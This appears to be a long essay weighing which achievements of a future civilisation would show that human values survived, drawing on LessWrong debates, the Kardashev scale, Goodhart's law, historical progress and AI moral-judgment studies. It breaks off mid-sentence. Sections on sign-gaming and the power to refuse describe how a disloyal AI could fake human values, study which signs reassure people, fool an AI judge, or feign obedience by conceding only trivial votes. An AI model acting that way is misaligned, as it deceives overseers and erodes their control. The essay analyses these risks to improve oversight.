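In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes holds that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour of brains. People are therefore the product of a lifetime of trial and reward, and uploads would be too. But some of the brain's rewards are social, such as the pleasure of a friend's approval or the discomfort of watching someone suffer, and these keep operating as long as the person keeps learning. An upload would keep these social rewards unless somebody edited them out. A language model's training text describes them, but its developers choose the rewards used in its later training.

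So the amount of reinforcement learning may matter less than what it rewards. A model rewarded only for passing tests learns, at that stage, more like AlphaZero than like a child. An AI judge with good principles could put some concern for people back into the rewards, but a clever model may fool a judge more easily than a test it can't alter. Dalrymple hopes for a method that combines the test's accuracy with the judge's wisdom, and lists it among the work still to be done.

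## How much each kind of achievement reveals about values

A test that a computer can mark has one advantage over a wise judge because nobody can dispute the score. In 2012, when he was 20, Dalrymple wanted an equally definite way to judge whole civilisations, and he chose technological progress. He defended the choice in the comments on *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (davidad, 2012), a LessWrong post about his plan to upload a worm. A reader, XiXiDu, had asked how such projects affected the chances of a good or bad singularity. Dalrymple answered that he valued technological progress for its own sake, so he found it hard to call a singularity good or bad.

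Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, tested this with an example. Suppose a single uploaded mind takes over the world and halts technological progress well short of what physics allows, to keep its rule stable. Dalrymple agreed that he would think this worse than other outcomes, and that he judged future civilisations mainly by how advanced their technology was.

One reason was that, over the long term, technology is a fairly good indicator that people suffer less, citing Europe compared with Africa. He knew of arguments that happiness had declined since 1950 while technology advanced, but he regarded the late twentieth century as "a bit of a 'dark age'" in which people had forgotten how to get to the Moon, and he expected it to pass. The other reason was that progress is easier to define than happiness. To measure suffering, one must first decide which parts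 of the universe count as separate beings that can suffer, but he thought one could measure complexity without deciding this. He added that superintelligences able to rewrite themselves would need a different concept of pleasure from ours, or they would switch their pleasure on and leave it on.

Wei Dai raised the case of farmers and hunter-gatherers, where better technology may have made life harder. He also pointed out that a universe with neither life nor technology would contain even less suffering. Nor is a goal good just because it is easy to define. Someone could propose maximising the smoothness of the universe, which is easier to define than technology, and Dalrymple would surely find that absurd.

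Wei Dai then asked whether Dalrymple valued technology as an end or as a sign of something else, such as life being good. Dalrymple's two reasons suggest different answers. If he values technology because it goes with less suffering, then he cares about suffering, a concept he says is too vague to use. His comparison of Europe with Africa is irrelevant if he values technology in itself. XiXiDu took him to mean that complexity is the only thing we can rate, so we should increase it whatever the outcome. On XiXiDu's account, even paperclip makers would keep exploring, and their offspring would develop complex values and enjoy pursuing them. Dalrymple agreed, saying he couldn't have put it better.

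Dalrymple was sure that more complexity would turn out well because he had "the utmost faith in Nature" to keep improving things on average. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, replied that the laws of physics don't favour good outcomes, and that a belief is evidence for itself only if someone holds it because it is true. Dalrymple conceded that he had chosen the word "faith" deliberately, but offered an argument from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible future happens. He assumed that the only stable end states are worthless ones, such as a burnt-out universe, so the value of each future must either sink towards zero or grow without limit. In the futures that sink, nobody will remember anything we did, so he concluded that he should act as if only the growing ones existed. This argument can't help us recognise a bad future, because it tells us to disregard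 all of them. One reader objected that it ignores our power to affect which kind of future we get, and another compared it to quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a gambler counts only the worlds where he survives.

### What makes a sign informative

Wei Dai also asked Dalrymple to imagine two paths to the future that lead to similar technology but different amounts of suffering. An observer who saw only the technology could not tell which path a civilisation had taken. In general, a sign is evidence that values were kept only if it is more likely when they are kept than when they are lost, as in the odds formula near the beginning of the dispute.

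Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a civilisation has kept human values. All figures here are invented. The observer looks for an achievement found in 95% of good futures and 90% of bad ones, then for a rarer sign found in 80% of good futures and 4% of bad ones.

| | In good futures | In bad futures | Chance that values survived, if the observer sees it | Chance if the observer finds it missing |
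|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common achievement | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Rarer sign | 80% | 4% | 95% | 17% |

Seeing the achievement raises the odds of a good future from 1 to 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, a chance of 51%. Seeing the rarer sign raises them to 80 ÷ 4, or 20, a chance of 95%. The sign is stronger evidence even though the achievement is more common in good futures. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so a pessimist who began at 10% would reach only 69% after seeing the rarer sign.

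Lacking a common achievement is stronger evidence about a civilisation's values than having it. If nearly every civilisation that keeps its values masters electricity, one that hasn't may have lost its values, even though mastering electricity would have been almost no evidence that it had kept them.

Once an observer has seen one of these achievements, the others add very little evidence about a civilisation's values. A civilisation with fusion power will probably also have fast ships and enormous telescopes, whatever it wants them for. Ten achievements like the one in the table would raise the chance from 50% to 63% only if they were independent.

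Nobody has a sample of singularities from which to calculate real percentages, and the figure for bad futures is especially hard to guess. Someone who imagines only paperclip makers will think a concert hall practically proves that values survived, because they have overlooked the well-kept dependants, whose machines give them concerts and decide everything else. Dalrymple applied this rule to his own changes of mind, but in his dialogue with Alfour he is wary of treating it as a complete method, because people using it are tempted to assume they have already thought of every possible explanation. He prefers to keep looking for new ones.

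### Energy

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev wanted to estimate how much power a distant civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, recounts that he sorted civilisations into three types by the energy they use. Type I was close to humanity's level at the time, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the types into a continuous scale, which people now usually write as:

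*K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10, where P is the civilisation's power in watts*

Each whole step therefore means ten billion times more power.

| Civilisation | Power in watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's Type I (his estimate for humanity in 1964) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Kardashev's Type II (the Sun) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III (a hundred billion Suns) | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

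This was a sensible measure for Kardashev's purpose, since the strength of a radio signal doesn't depend on whether its senders are kind. Musk uses it more ambitiously. In *Elon Musk explains why Starship is key to harnessing the Sun's power* (2026), a June interview, he calls harnessed power the "most objective metric" that visiting aliens could use to judge our progress, and notes that we use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Telecompetitor quotes a memo in which he describes launching a million data-centre satellites as a first step towards "a Kardashev II-level civilization".

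Energy use is an objective measure, but a paperclip maker that enclosed the Sun would score the same as a federation of happy democracies that did so. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, whether a civilisation wants happy minds or knowledge. Because of this instrumental convergence, high energy use is about equally likely in good and bad futures.

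A low score on the Kardashev scale isn't a reliable warning either. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible could do up to 10³⁰ times more by gathering its resources now and staying dormant until the far future, and it would be almost invisible until then. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) points out that the Kardashev scale assumes continuous growth in energy use, and many later researchers also assume that civilisations spread through space. Under these assumptions, a civilisation that stopped growing because it had enough would be mistaken for one that had failed.

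Heavy energy use might even be evidence that a civilisation has lost human values. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of civilisations that lost human values enclose every star within reach, but only 60% of those that kept them do, because the rest leave some stars as wilderness or stop for other reasons. An observer who initially gave a civilisation a 50% chance of having kept human values should lower that to 40% after seeing that it had enclosed every star within reach.

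The scale does not even measure capability very well. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses it for sophisticated computation, and that Sagan wanted to account for how much information a civilisation could secure and transmit. Gurses calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950, but K doesn't reflect this change. He proposes counting how many times per second a civilisation could set some feature of matter to a value it has specified. Any design or template would qualify, so arranging atoms into a paperclip would count as much as arranging them into an equally intricate violin.

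*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) defends the Kardashev levels as a crude measure with no obvious better replacement. It considers using the lifespan that a species has achieved instead, but notes that this might depend on how much individuals matter to that species. That dependence makes lifespan a worse measure of technology, but it is the main reason to use lifespan as evidence of what a civilisation cares about. A mind that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to extend anyone's life, unless it needed them as workers. A good measure of capability should give the same result whatever a civilisation wants, so it will usually be a poor sign of values.

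### Wealth and science

Good priced his ultraintelligent machine in pounds, and economists often describe a singularity by how quickly output doubles. Output has so far been a partial sign of human values because statisticians add up goods by their prices, prices depend on what buyers want, and all the buyers have been people. If machines come to own most of the money, prices will mainly reflect what the machines want. Even when all the buyers were human, Simon Kuznets, who drew up the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from its national income.

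*Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely without selling anything to a person. National accounts would count each new robot as investment but leave out the steel used to make it, to avoid double counting. Output could then double every year even if there were nobody to enjoy it.

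Most economic output could also stop serving people while they still lived well. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder outcome in which people keep their wealth through shares or government payments. GDP would grow rapidly, but eventually almost all activity might go into building computers for calculations that people could neither understand nor use. Statisticians could track household consumption instead to see whether people were getting anything, but they could not tell from it who was making the decisions, since well-kept dependants also consume plenty.

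Scientific discovery is weak evidence of a mind's values, because the paperclip maker studied physics too. This is so even though discovery seems a purer achievement than wealth and many people would be sorry if it stopped. Even research that looks useless reveals little, because a mind planning billions of years ahead would know that such research can turn out to be useful, as number theory did when it became the basis of modern cryptography.

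An observer can learn more about a civilisation's values from the questions it chooses than from its rate of discovery. Someone who spends decades deciphering a dead language, or treating a disease that affects forty people, probably cares about the language or the forty people. The discoveries a civilisation chose not to make may be even better evidence. If an experiment would reveal a great deal but hurt someone, a mind that cares only about results has no reason to cancel it unless it fears being caught. Such restraint would show that something besides knowledge mattered, though perhaps only stability, as with Wei Dai's upload. By Dalrymple's 2012 measure, cancelling the experiment would only make the civilisation worse.

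### Complexity

Dalrymple suggested two measures of progress, sophistication and integrated information. Sophistication builds on the best-known measure of an object's complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "ab" need only a short program, but a million random letters need one about as long as themselves, so noise scores highest. Sophistication counts only the part of the program that describes patterns, not the part that lists random details, so a novel should score higher than either the repetitions or the random letters.

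The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised integrated information to measure how much a system works as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and he thinks it measures consciousness. In another of his early LessWrong comments, Dalrymple, posting as davidad, was confident that Tononi was "on to something" but less confident that it should be called consciousness.

Both measures are harder to use than he implied when he called happiness vague. No program can find the shortest description of every object, and calculating integrated information takes impossibly long for anything much bigger than a toy network. Integrated information can also give strange results. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a plain grid of logic gates could have more of it than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and concluded that the grid would be conscious.

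The larger problem is that terrible things can be complex. The trenches of the First World War had far more structure than the beet fields they replaced. Soares's puppet shows, which no audience watches, would also score well on complexity. Vaniver, a reader who was sympathetic to Dalrymple in 2012, argued that a general intelligence has to care about many things, such as the future and its own survival. He thought the result might be a vibrant interstellar civilisation that worships paperclips and uses them as money. Another reader answered that the machine would fill the universe with paperclips once it no longer needed to cooperate with people. Vaniver agreed that humans would die in that scenario but did not think the universe would be dead. If he was right, complexity would survive whether or not human values did, so an observer could learn nothing about those values from it.

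### Alexander's list

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, lists considerations that might make AI successors acceptable. He asks whether they would be conscious, exist as distinct individuals, merge with humans, or have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He would be most willing to accept them if they did not replace us by force. Some of these considerations are signs of values, while others are things he values directly.

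Alexander separates physics, which even a paperclip maker will study, from art and music, which it might not have. He thinks art may come mostly from a drive to signal, and music seems to be a by-product of how the human brain happens to work. Ruthless optimisation for one goal might remove both. Art is therefore a better sign of a good future than physics, because it would be less common in bad ones.

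Art would not be rare in every future without human values. Machines might keep producing songs because songs keep people docile, or because they are still following an old instruction. An outside observer might also fail to recognise real art. Alexander expects a good successor's art to be as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. The observer might also mistake a galaxy of identical, carefully arranged paperclips for a monument, because they would have no apparent use. To tell whether they were art, the observer would need to know whether anybody had wanted to look at them.

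Distinct individuals are easier to recognise than art, but they could also more easily exist without human values. Alexander notes that there are already millions of instances of GPT, though a crowd of them might behave more like a hive mind than a nation. The paperclip maker in his pessimistic story also has many centres, because signals take too long to cross the galaxy.

Alexander is most confident about merging, which he does not expect to happen by default. He points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this. For about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects merged minds to end up worse than pure AI in the same way. If he is right, merging would be quite a good sign about a civilisation's values, because sentiment is the most obvious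 explanation for keeping human parts that make its minds less capable.

Consciousness has more supporters than anything else on the list. Alexander thinks losing it forever might be a total loss, and Faggella requires it of a worthy successor. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, quotes Musk's aim to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". But consciousness can exist without human values, as it does in the miserable laboratory specimens and in Bostrom's drudges.

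Consciousness also can't easily serve as a proxy for values, because it is so hard to observe. Alexander mentions that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them, but nobody knows whether a mind needs them to be conscious. An observer would need some other sign of consciousness, such as what the machines report about themselves, and that sign might be misleading.

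*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a statement of effective accelerationism, dismisses the worry about unconscious "zombie" minds, arguing that evolution would put them at a disadvantage. It supposes that any sufficiently advanced intelligence becomes conscious. If this is right, a successful civilisation will be conscious whatever its values, so its consciousness would not be evidence of human values, though it might still be a reason to be glad that the civilisation exists. Consciousness would be evidence of a civilisation's values only if it were rare and detectable, and in that case we would also have the most reason to fear losing it.

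The last condition concerns how the successors came to power. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to win, and says that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought. Minds that care about people are more likely to take over peacefully than minds that don't, so a peaceful handover is some evidence that the successors care. But a machine that doesn't care could also wait for people to hand over power or dwindle in comfort, and it would then control the records of what happened.

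### When the sign becomes the aim

All of these judgements assume that nobody is trying to produce the sign. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He meant monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some reportedly left people waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when a patient entered the building.

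Before the target, short waits were a sign of a well-run hospital, because badly run ones rarely achieved them. Once managers' jobs depended on short waits, badly run hospitals achieved them too. Pressure to produce a sign mainly raises the second percentage in the rule for evidence, which is how often the sign appears when the real thing is missing. If the rarer sign in the earlier example came to appear in 60% of bad futures instead of 4%, seeing the same sign would raise a 50% probability to only 57%, instead of 95%.

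This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a government chooses, from a hundred economic plans, the one that would reach Type II soonest. A plan that reserves a tenth of its energy for hospitals, parks and theatres will lose to an otherwise identical plan that reserves nothing. The winning plan will be excellent at gathering energy, which is what the government asked for, but the harder the government searches, the less room the plan will leave for anything else. If the score depended only on power used, a furnace heating empty space would count as much as a school using the same power.

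Effective accelerationists already treat energy as more than a sign, since the *Notes* present capturing more of it as following the "will of the universe". A commenter asks readers to suppose that their mother has cancer. The doctor could treat it, but explains in detailed chemical terms that the universe intends her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger organisms. Even if the chemistry is correct, it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

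Deception makes achievements even less reliable as evidence of values. A machine that needed people's trust for a while could study which signs reassured them. Alexander's list is public, and anyone who wanted approval for a successor could make sure it had art to show and a talent for philosophy. The most reliable signs are therefore ones where having the real trait is easier than faking it. For example, the easiest way to pass as a Welsh speaker through a long evening among Welsh speakers is to learn Welsh. Goertzel hoped that a machine short of computing power would likewise find it easier to have human values than to fake them, but a superintelligence might find both easy.

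### The power to refuse

People's continuing power to refuse or reverse decisions seems to be a rarer sign that values have survived, rather than an achievement common to good and bad futures. If people can stop what they object to, their values still shape events, which is close to what preserving values means. This power also tends to disappear in bad futures. A machine with other aims is set back whenever people overrule it, and where competition causes the harm, a company that waits for human approval falls behind one that doesn't. A distant astronomer couldn't see this power, but people living through a singularity could test it by refusing something.

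In some good futures, people would not have the power to refuse. They might give it up deliberately, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. The future Dalrymple now hopes for would have no human veto either. The power to refuse also doesn't show whose values count, since a dictator could be the only person who has it.

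The simplest way for a disloyal machine to fake obedience would be to let people win when the outcome doesn't matter. People might vote down a hundred proposals a year about street names and concert programmes but never see one about who controls the power stations. Refusals are a useful test when they would deprive a disloyal machine of something it badly needs, such as more computing power or freedom from inspection. Even then, a machine might comply because it is still weak and would be switched off if it openly defied people. Its compliance would then show only that people could still enforce it, and compliance in a drill announced in advance would show even less.

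People can also keep the right to refuse but lose the ability to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a thirty-year process in which the forms of democracy persist but lose their substance because people can no longer understand what is being decided. Parliament might still vote on every law, but members who couldn't understand the laws would have no basis for choosing between them. Dependence has a similar effect. Islanders can vote to expel their only electricity company, but most won't because they need the power. Reversal would also be less useful if decisions took effect in seconds, because a decision could kill someone or melt an ice sheet before anybody had read it.

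A fake is hardest to detect when people could refuse it but never want to. *Memetic Capture* argues that people can in principle notice losing economic or political power, but may not notice a change in their culture, because culture forms the preferences they would use to judge the change. If AI gradually changes what people find beautiful or worth protecting, they will experience this as wanting different things, so they will feel no loss and see nothing to resist. The paper concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations are not enough, since they rely on people recognising the problem.

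A century without a single serious refusal could therefore mean that the machines were doing what people wanted, or that people had come to want whatever the machines did. Comparing these people with others whom the machines had not influenced could help an observer tell which. It would be harder to manufacture objections from the people Dalrymple wants to keep away from AI. But they could stop something only if there were enough of them, with enough of a vote.

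## What history shows about technical and moral progress

Dalrymple was relying on history when he called technology a fairly good indicator that people suffer less, and the past two centuries support him better than any earlier period would. In 1800 the average newborn could expect to live less than 30 years, and no country had a life expectancy above 40, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long* (2018). By 2019 the world average had reached 72.6 years, slightly above the highest national figure in 1950, which was Norway's. Life expectancy has more than doubled in every region. Fewer children die, and people of every age can also expect to live longer.

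The share of people in extreme poverty has fallen too. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, estimated the cost of a basic diet, a tiny place to live and some heating in each country and year. By that measure, 76% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10% in 2018. About 760 million people were extremely poor in both years, because the population had grown more than sevenfold. The early figures are rough, since the price surveys behind the method began only in 1924. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, uses the World Bank's line of $3 a day and also puts the present rate at about 10%. He warns that it will rise to about 15% by 2050 if countries continue on their current paths.

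No country still has the old laws that allowed people to own slaves, though practice changed more slowly. By Our World in Data's count, cited in Human Progress' *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor*, forced labour was common in almost 100 countries at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024. The count comes from surveys of about 3,500 experts (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser, 2026, *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor*). It includes a country only if forced labour is at least substantial and the state organises it, accepts it or fails to contain it. Much abuse falls below that threshold. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) reports that 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021 and 22 million were in forced marriages. The World Economic Forum (2020) reports that almost half of the UN's member states had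 no criminal law against slavery.

Universal voting rights came late but then spread quickly. New Zealand became the first country to have them in 1893. *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026) counts fewer than two dozen countries with them in 1945 and almost 150 when the Cold War ended. But it also reports that the number of electoral democracies fell from 130 in 2015 to 117 in 2025. Technology has kept advancing since 1978, but the average person's level of democracy is back where it was that year, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which counts democracies differently and finds only 87.

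### How closely progress followed wealth

Wealth alone does not seem to have produced these gains. The OECD's *Then and now* (2018), a long-run comparison by an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that in the decades before about 1870, richer countries had on average lower life expectancy and more murders than poorer ones, and were no more democratic. Then cheap American food lowered prices in Europe, and the germ theory of disease made medicine and sanitation more effective. Many industrial countries also became democracies, and their governments limited working hours and banned child labour, probably because workers now had the vote.

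During the twentieth century, life expectancy rose 15 years more than growth in output would predict. The extra years came largely from medical knowledge and public health, which are also capabilities, so this doesn't separate welfare from capability. It does mean that GDP misses much of the capability that kept people alive. In Venezuela, by contrast, oil produced high output per person, but people were not correspondingly healthier, better educated or safer from murder.

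Poverty follows income more directly, though still loosely. Moatsos finds a correlation of −0.59 between a country's output per person and its rate of extreme poverty, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation. Differences in output therefore account for only about a third of the differences in poverty. No society without modern medicine has had a life expectancy of 70, so capability was necessary for the gains, but whether a country used it for its own people depended heavily on politics.

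### Farmers, slaves and chickens

Wei Dai's example of farmers and hunter-gatherers is probably the oldest case of technology advancing while lives got worse. The anthropologist George Armelagos and his colleagues examined skeletons from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. The farmers showed signs of anaemia about four times as often as the foragers who had lived there before, and signs of infected bone about three times as often. Researchers have found similar declines at many other sites, though not at all of them. Skeletons can mislead, because disease takes time to mark bone, so the skeletons of people who died quickly may look healthier than those of people strong enough to survive.

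Farming produced more food per acre, and most of the extra food went to supporting a larger population, as Malthus would have expected. Farming also made cities, writing and eventually vaccines possible, but the farmers who went hungry never benefited from them. A great advance can therefore be bad for many generations before it turns out to be good. However, this example is weak evidence about values, because the first farmers presumably cared about much the same things as their foraging grandparents.

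The cotton gin shows that a technical advance can expand a moral wrong. Eli Whitney patented the machine, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, in 1794. It saved labour but raised the demand for slaves. Prologue Magazine recounts that cotton became so profitable that planters rapidly increased both their acreage and the number of slaves who worked it. Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* puts American output at 3,135 bales in 1790 and 731,452 in 1830. The census counted 697,624 slaves in 1790 and 3,953,760 in 1860.

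These totals don't measure the gin's effect by themselves, because the enslaved population would have grown somewhat without it. The free population grew even faster, partly through immigration, so by NCpedia's figures the enslaved share of Americans fell from 16% in 1810 to 13% in 1860. Slavery's geographic spread is better evidence. Planters took it into the interior and the lower Mississippi valley along with cotton. The gin made this cruelty more profitable but didn't force anyone into it. Northern states had access to the same inventions and were abolishing slavery, although abolition cost northerners less because they couldn't grow cotton.

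The third case, factory farming, is still growing. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Breeding, antibiotics and heated sheds let farmers keep thousands of birds under one roof, and people bought more meat as they grew richer.

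If farmed chickens can suffer, the total suffering that people cause may well have risen since 1900, even as human lives improved. Concern for animals has also grown in that time, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for hens. Chickens are a rough precedent for living alongside something far more capable, though unlike people with AI, they had no part in designing the more capable party.

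### The planets nobody sees

Optimists sometimes trace progress much further back, from microbes to minds to modern medicine. Bostrom agrees that this long history looks like a trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness, but he has two objections to the Panglossian view, which trusts the trend to continue. Much of the progress may have been luck, and even if it was inevitable, the trend may end, as it does in his stories of the outsourcers and the drudges.

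We can't easily tell whether we were lucky, because only those who exist and survived can look at the evidence. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Bostrom supposes that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. The table compares a million such planets with a million in a universe where observers evolve on 90% of them (an invented figure).

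| | Friendly universe | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where life begins | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets that produce observers | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those observers who find that life on their planet never died out | 100% | 100% |

Observers in both universes look back on billions of years of success, so this record doesn't change the odds that they are in one rather than the other. Philosophers on all thousand lucky planets in Bostrom's example might argue that life tends to turn out well.

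Some philosophers object that our existence is itself evidence. The friendly universe has 900 times as many planets with observers, so they would favour it by 900 to 1. Bostrom has argued elsewhere against this reasoning because it would make us almost certain, before looking, that the universe is extremely crowded. He thinks only a detailed study of evolution could get round the selection effect. Such a study might count how many times a useful trait evolved independently. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it was probably not a fluke once animals existed, but only one species on Earth has built radios.

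The selection effect hides only failures that leave nobody alive to record them. If life expectancy had stayed at 30 or slavery had spread everywhere, people would still be here to record it, so the effect doesn't undermine the figures since 1800. It does undermine our record of avoiding a nuclear war that kills everyone. Ordinary luck may still explain much of the recent progress. Herre and colleagues count 20 democracies in the early 1930s and nine by the end of the decade, and a different result in the Second World War might have kept the number that low.

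### Agreement that may run out

Many people expect moral progress to continue because they think people who know more and reason better will come to agree about what is good. Some readers of drafts of the essay by MacAskill and his colleague even thought that, under the right conditions, a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering the right values and acting on them. Forethought rejects two common arguments for this convergence, one based on present agreement and the other on past progress.

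People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, because these help with almost any aim. This agreement is a kind of instrumental convergence among humans. Once everybody has plenty of these goods, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might turn life into featureless bliss. Someone who thinks people should get what they want could see this as a disaster, because hardly anyone would still want anything.

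Some moral agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president received a revelation against the practice after heavy pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also not yet reflected very much on their values, and small differences between them could grow into large ones as they reflect further. With advanced technology, people could also alter their own minds and take advice from AIs trained in different ways, which would increase their disagreements.

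The argument from past progress is weakened by the fact that we judge history by the values it gave us, a problem that also arises in the debate over successionism. Forethought also asks what caused the progress. Liberal values may have spread because of accidents, such as where the industrial revolution began and who won the Cold War. They may have helped modern economies grow, or countries may have adopted them to trade more easily and avoid wars. None of these causes gives us much reason to expect further progress once machines have replaced human labour.

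Even if a cause of moral progress keeps working, it may not be enough for the problems that remain. Groups that suffered discrimination won much of their progress themselves, by persuading, protesting and going on strike. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, which would remove the usual warning that something is wrong.

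Forethought sets a very high standard, though. It asks whether we will reach a future with most of the value that any future could have, and it assumes that few possible futures come close. MacAskill estimates that the future's expected value, provided we survive, is 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% before he considered these arguments. People's values could still plainly shape a future that falls far short of the best. The essay therefore weakens the hope of a near-perfect future more than the hope that values will be preserved, although it does suggest that people who reflected for long enough might want incompatible things.

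The essay presents trade as more promising than agreement. If most people wanted an ordinary good life and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted. But a group can trade only if it has something to offer or the power to withhold consent, and fewer groups would have either if a few people or machines held all the power.

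### When rulers needed people

The past link between capability and welfare may have depended on ordinary people's bargaining power. Armies needed healthy recruits, firms needed workers who could read, and treasuries needed people with incomes to tax. This is the reasoning behind concerns about gradual disempowerment.

Being needed protects you only if you can refuse, or if force would spoil the work. Planters needed slaves, and farmers need chickens, but that need doesn't protect them. The Soviet Union was among the economies that grew by 5–10% a year in the first stages of central planning, on the OECD's figures, yet Herre and colleagues date the end of its large-scale forced labour to 1954. An overseer can force people to pick cotton because he can weigh what they pick, but it is much harder to frighten a doctor into making a good diagnosis. The period before 1870 fits this pattern, since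 mill owners needed workers but could replace the sick ones with new arrivals from the countryside.

This power to refuse also helps to explain the growth of political rights. Human Progress, a website with an optimistic view of history, attributes women's right to vote to Enlightenment ideas of equality and to the economic independence women gained from the Industrial Revolution. If machines did all the work, people would lose the independence that comes from wages, even though the ideas could survive. A ruler with robot soldiers would also not have to worry about mutiny.

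The abolition of slavery is the best evidence that moral concern can bring about change without self-interest. Getz's *Why Was Slavery Abolished?* sets out morals, economics and activism as the rival explanations. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were already in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that they were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a very profitable evil largely because many of its people had come to hate it. But those people could petition Parliament, and the slaves in Haiti had shown that they could win a war.

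Optimists can add that rich societies already look after many people whose work they don't need. Governments pay pensions to those who will never work again and fund care for people with severe disabilities. Norway was a healthy democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one afterwards, unlike Venezuela. Institutions that developed while rulers depended on the public may therefore outlast that dependence. These examples are only partial evidence, though, because pensioners vote and have working children, and Norway still needs its workers.

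Optimists also expect abundance to make people more generous. Most people look after themselves first, but one person can enjoy only so much, and there is nearly always more good to do. Someone a million times richer than today's millionaires might therefore spend almost everything on others, even with only a mild wish to help. Forethought thinks this argument has some force, but points out that selfish wishes can be limitless, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

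Even 6% could be enough to live on. If billionaires' incomes grew a thousandfold and they shared the same proportion equally among everyone now alive, each person would receive about $6,000 a year, more than five times the extreme poverty line that Mahler uses. With machines making most things cheap, people might live very well on that, but they would be living on gifts, much like the well-kept dependants.

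## What present AI systems show

People who lived on such gifts would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines, and perhaps of the machines themselves. Researchers can't yet study machines that powerful, but they can study whether the more capable of today's AI systems also behave better.

We can't learn from present AI systems how a singularity would end, because people can still switch these systems off and the companies that build them try hard to make them behave. If a company's most capable model is also its best behaved, that may only mean that the company spent more on training it to be good. Bad behaviour is a little more informative. If a model that can do original mathematics also cheats, that much capability isn't enough to make a model honest, at least with that kind of training.

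Most studies of AI morality measure a model's answers. Researchers infer its moral knowledge from those answers, but the answers don't establish how it would act. A cashier may know that the money in the till belongs to the shop, say so at a job interview, and still steal some of it. Employers have long experience of how well interviews predict behaviour at work, but we have very little experience of how well an AI model's answers predict its actions.

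### Whom to save and what to condemn

Larger language models make choices more like people's in traffic dilemmas. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models, ranging from 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about a trillion. The questions came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which volunteers around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone.

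Most of the models answered 10,000 questions, which varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, social status, number and species. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it altered the model's choices. This gave nine numbers for the model (m) to compare with the nine for people (h):

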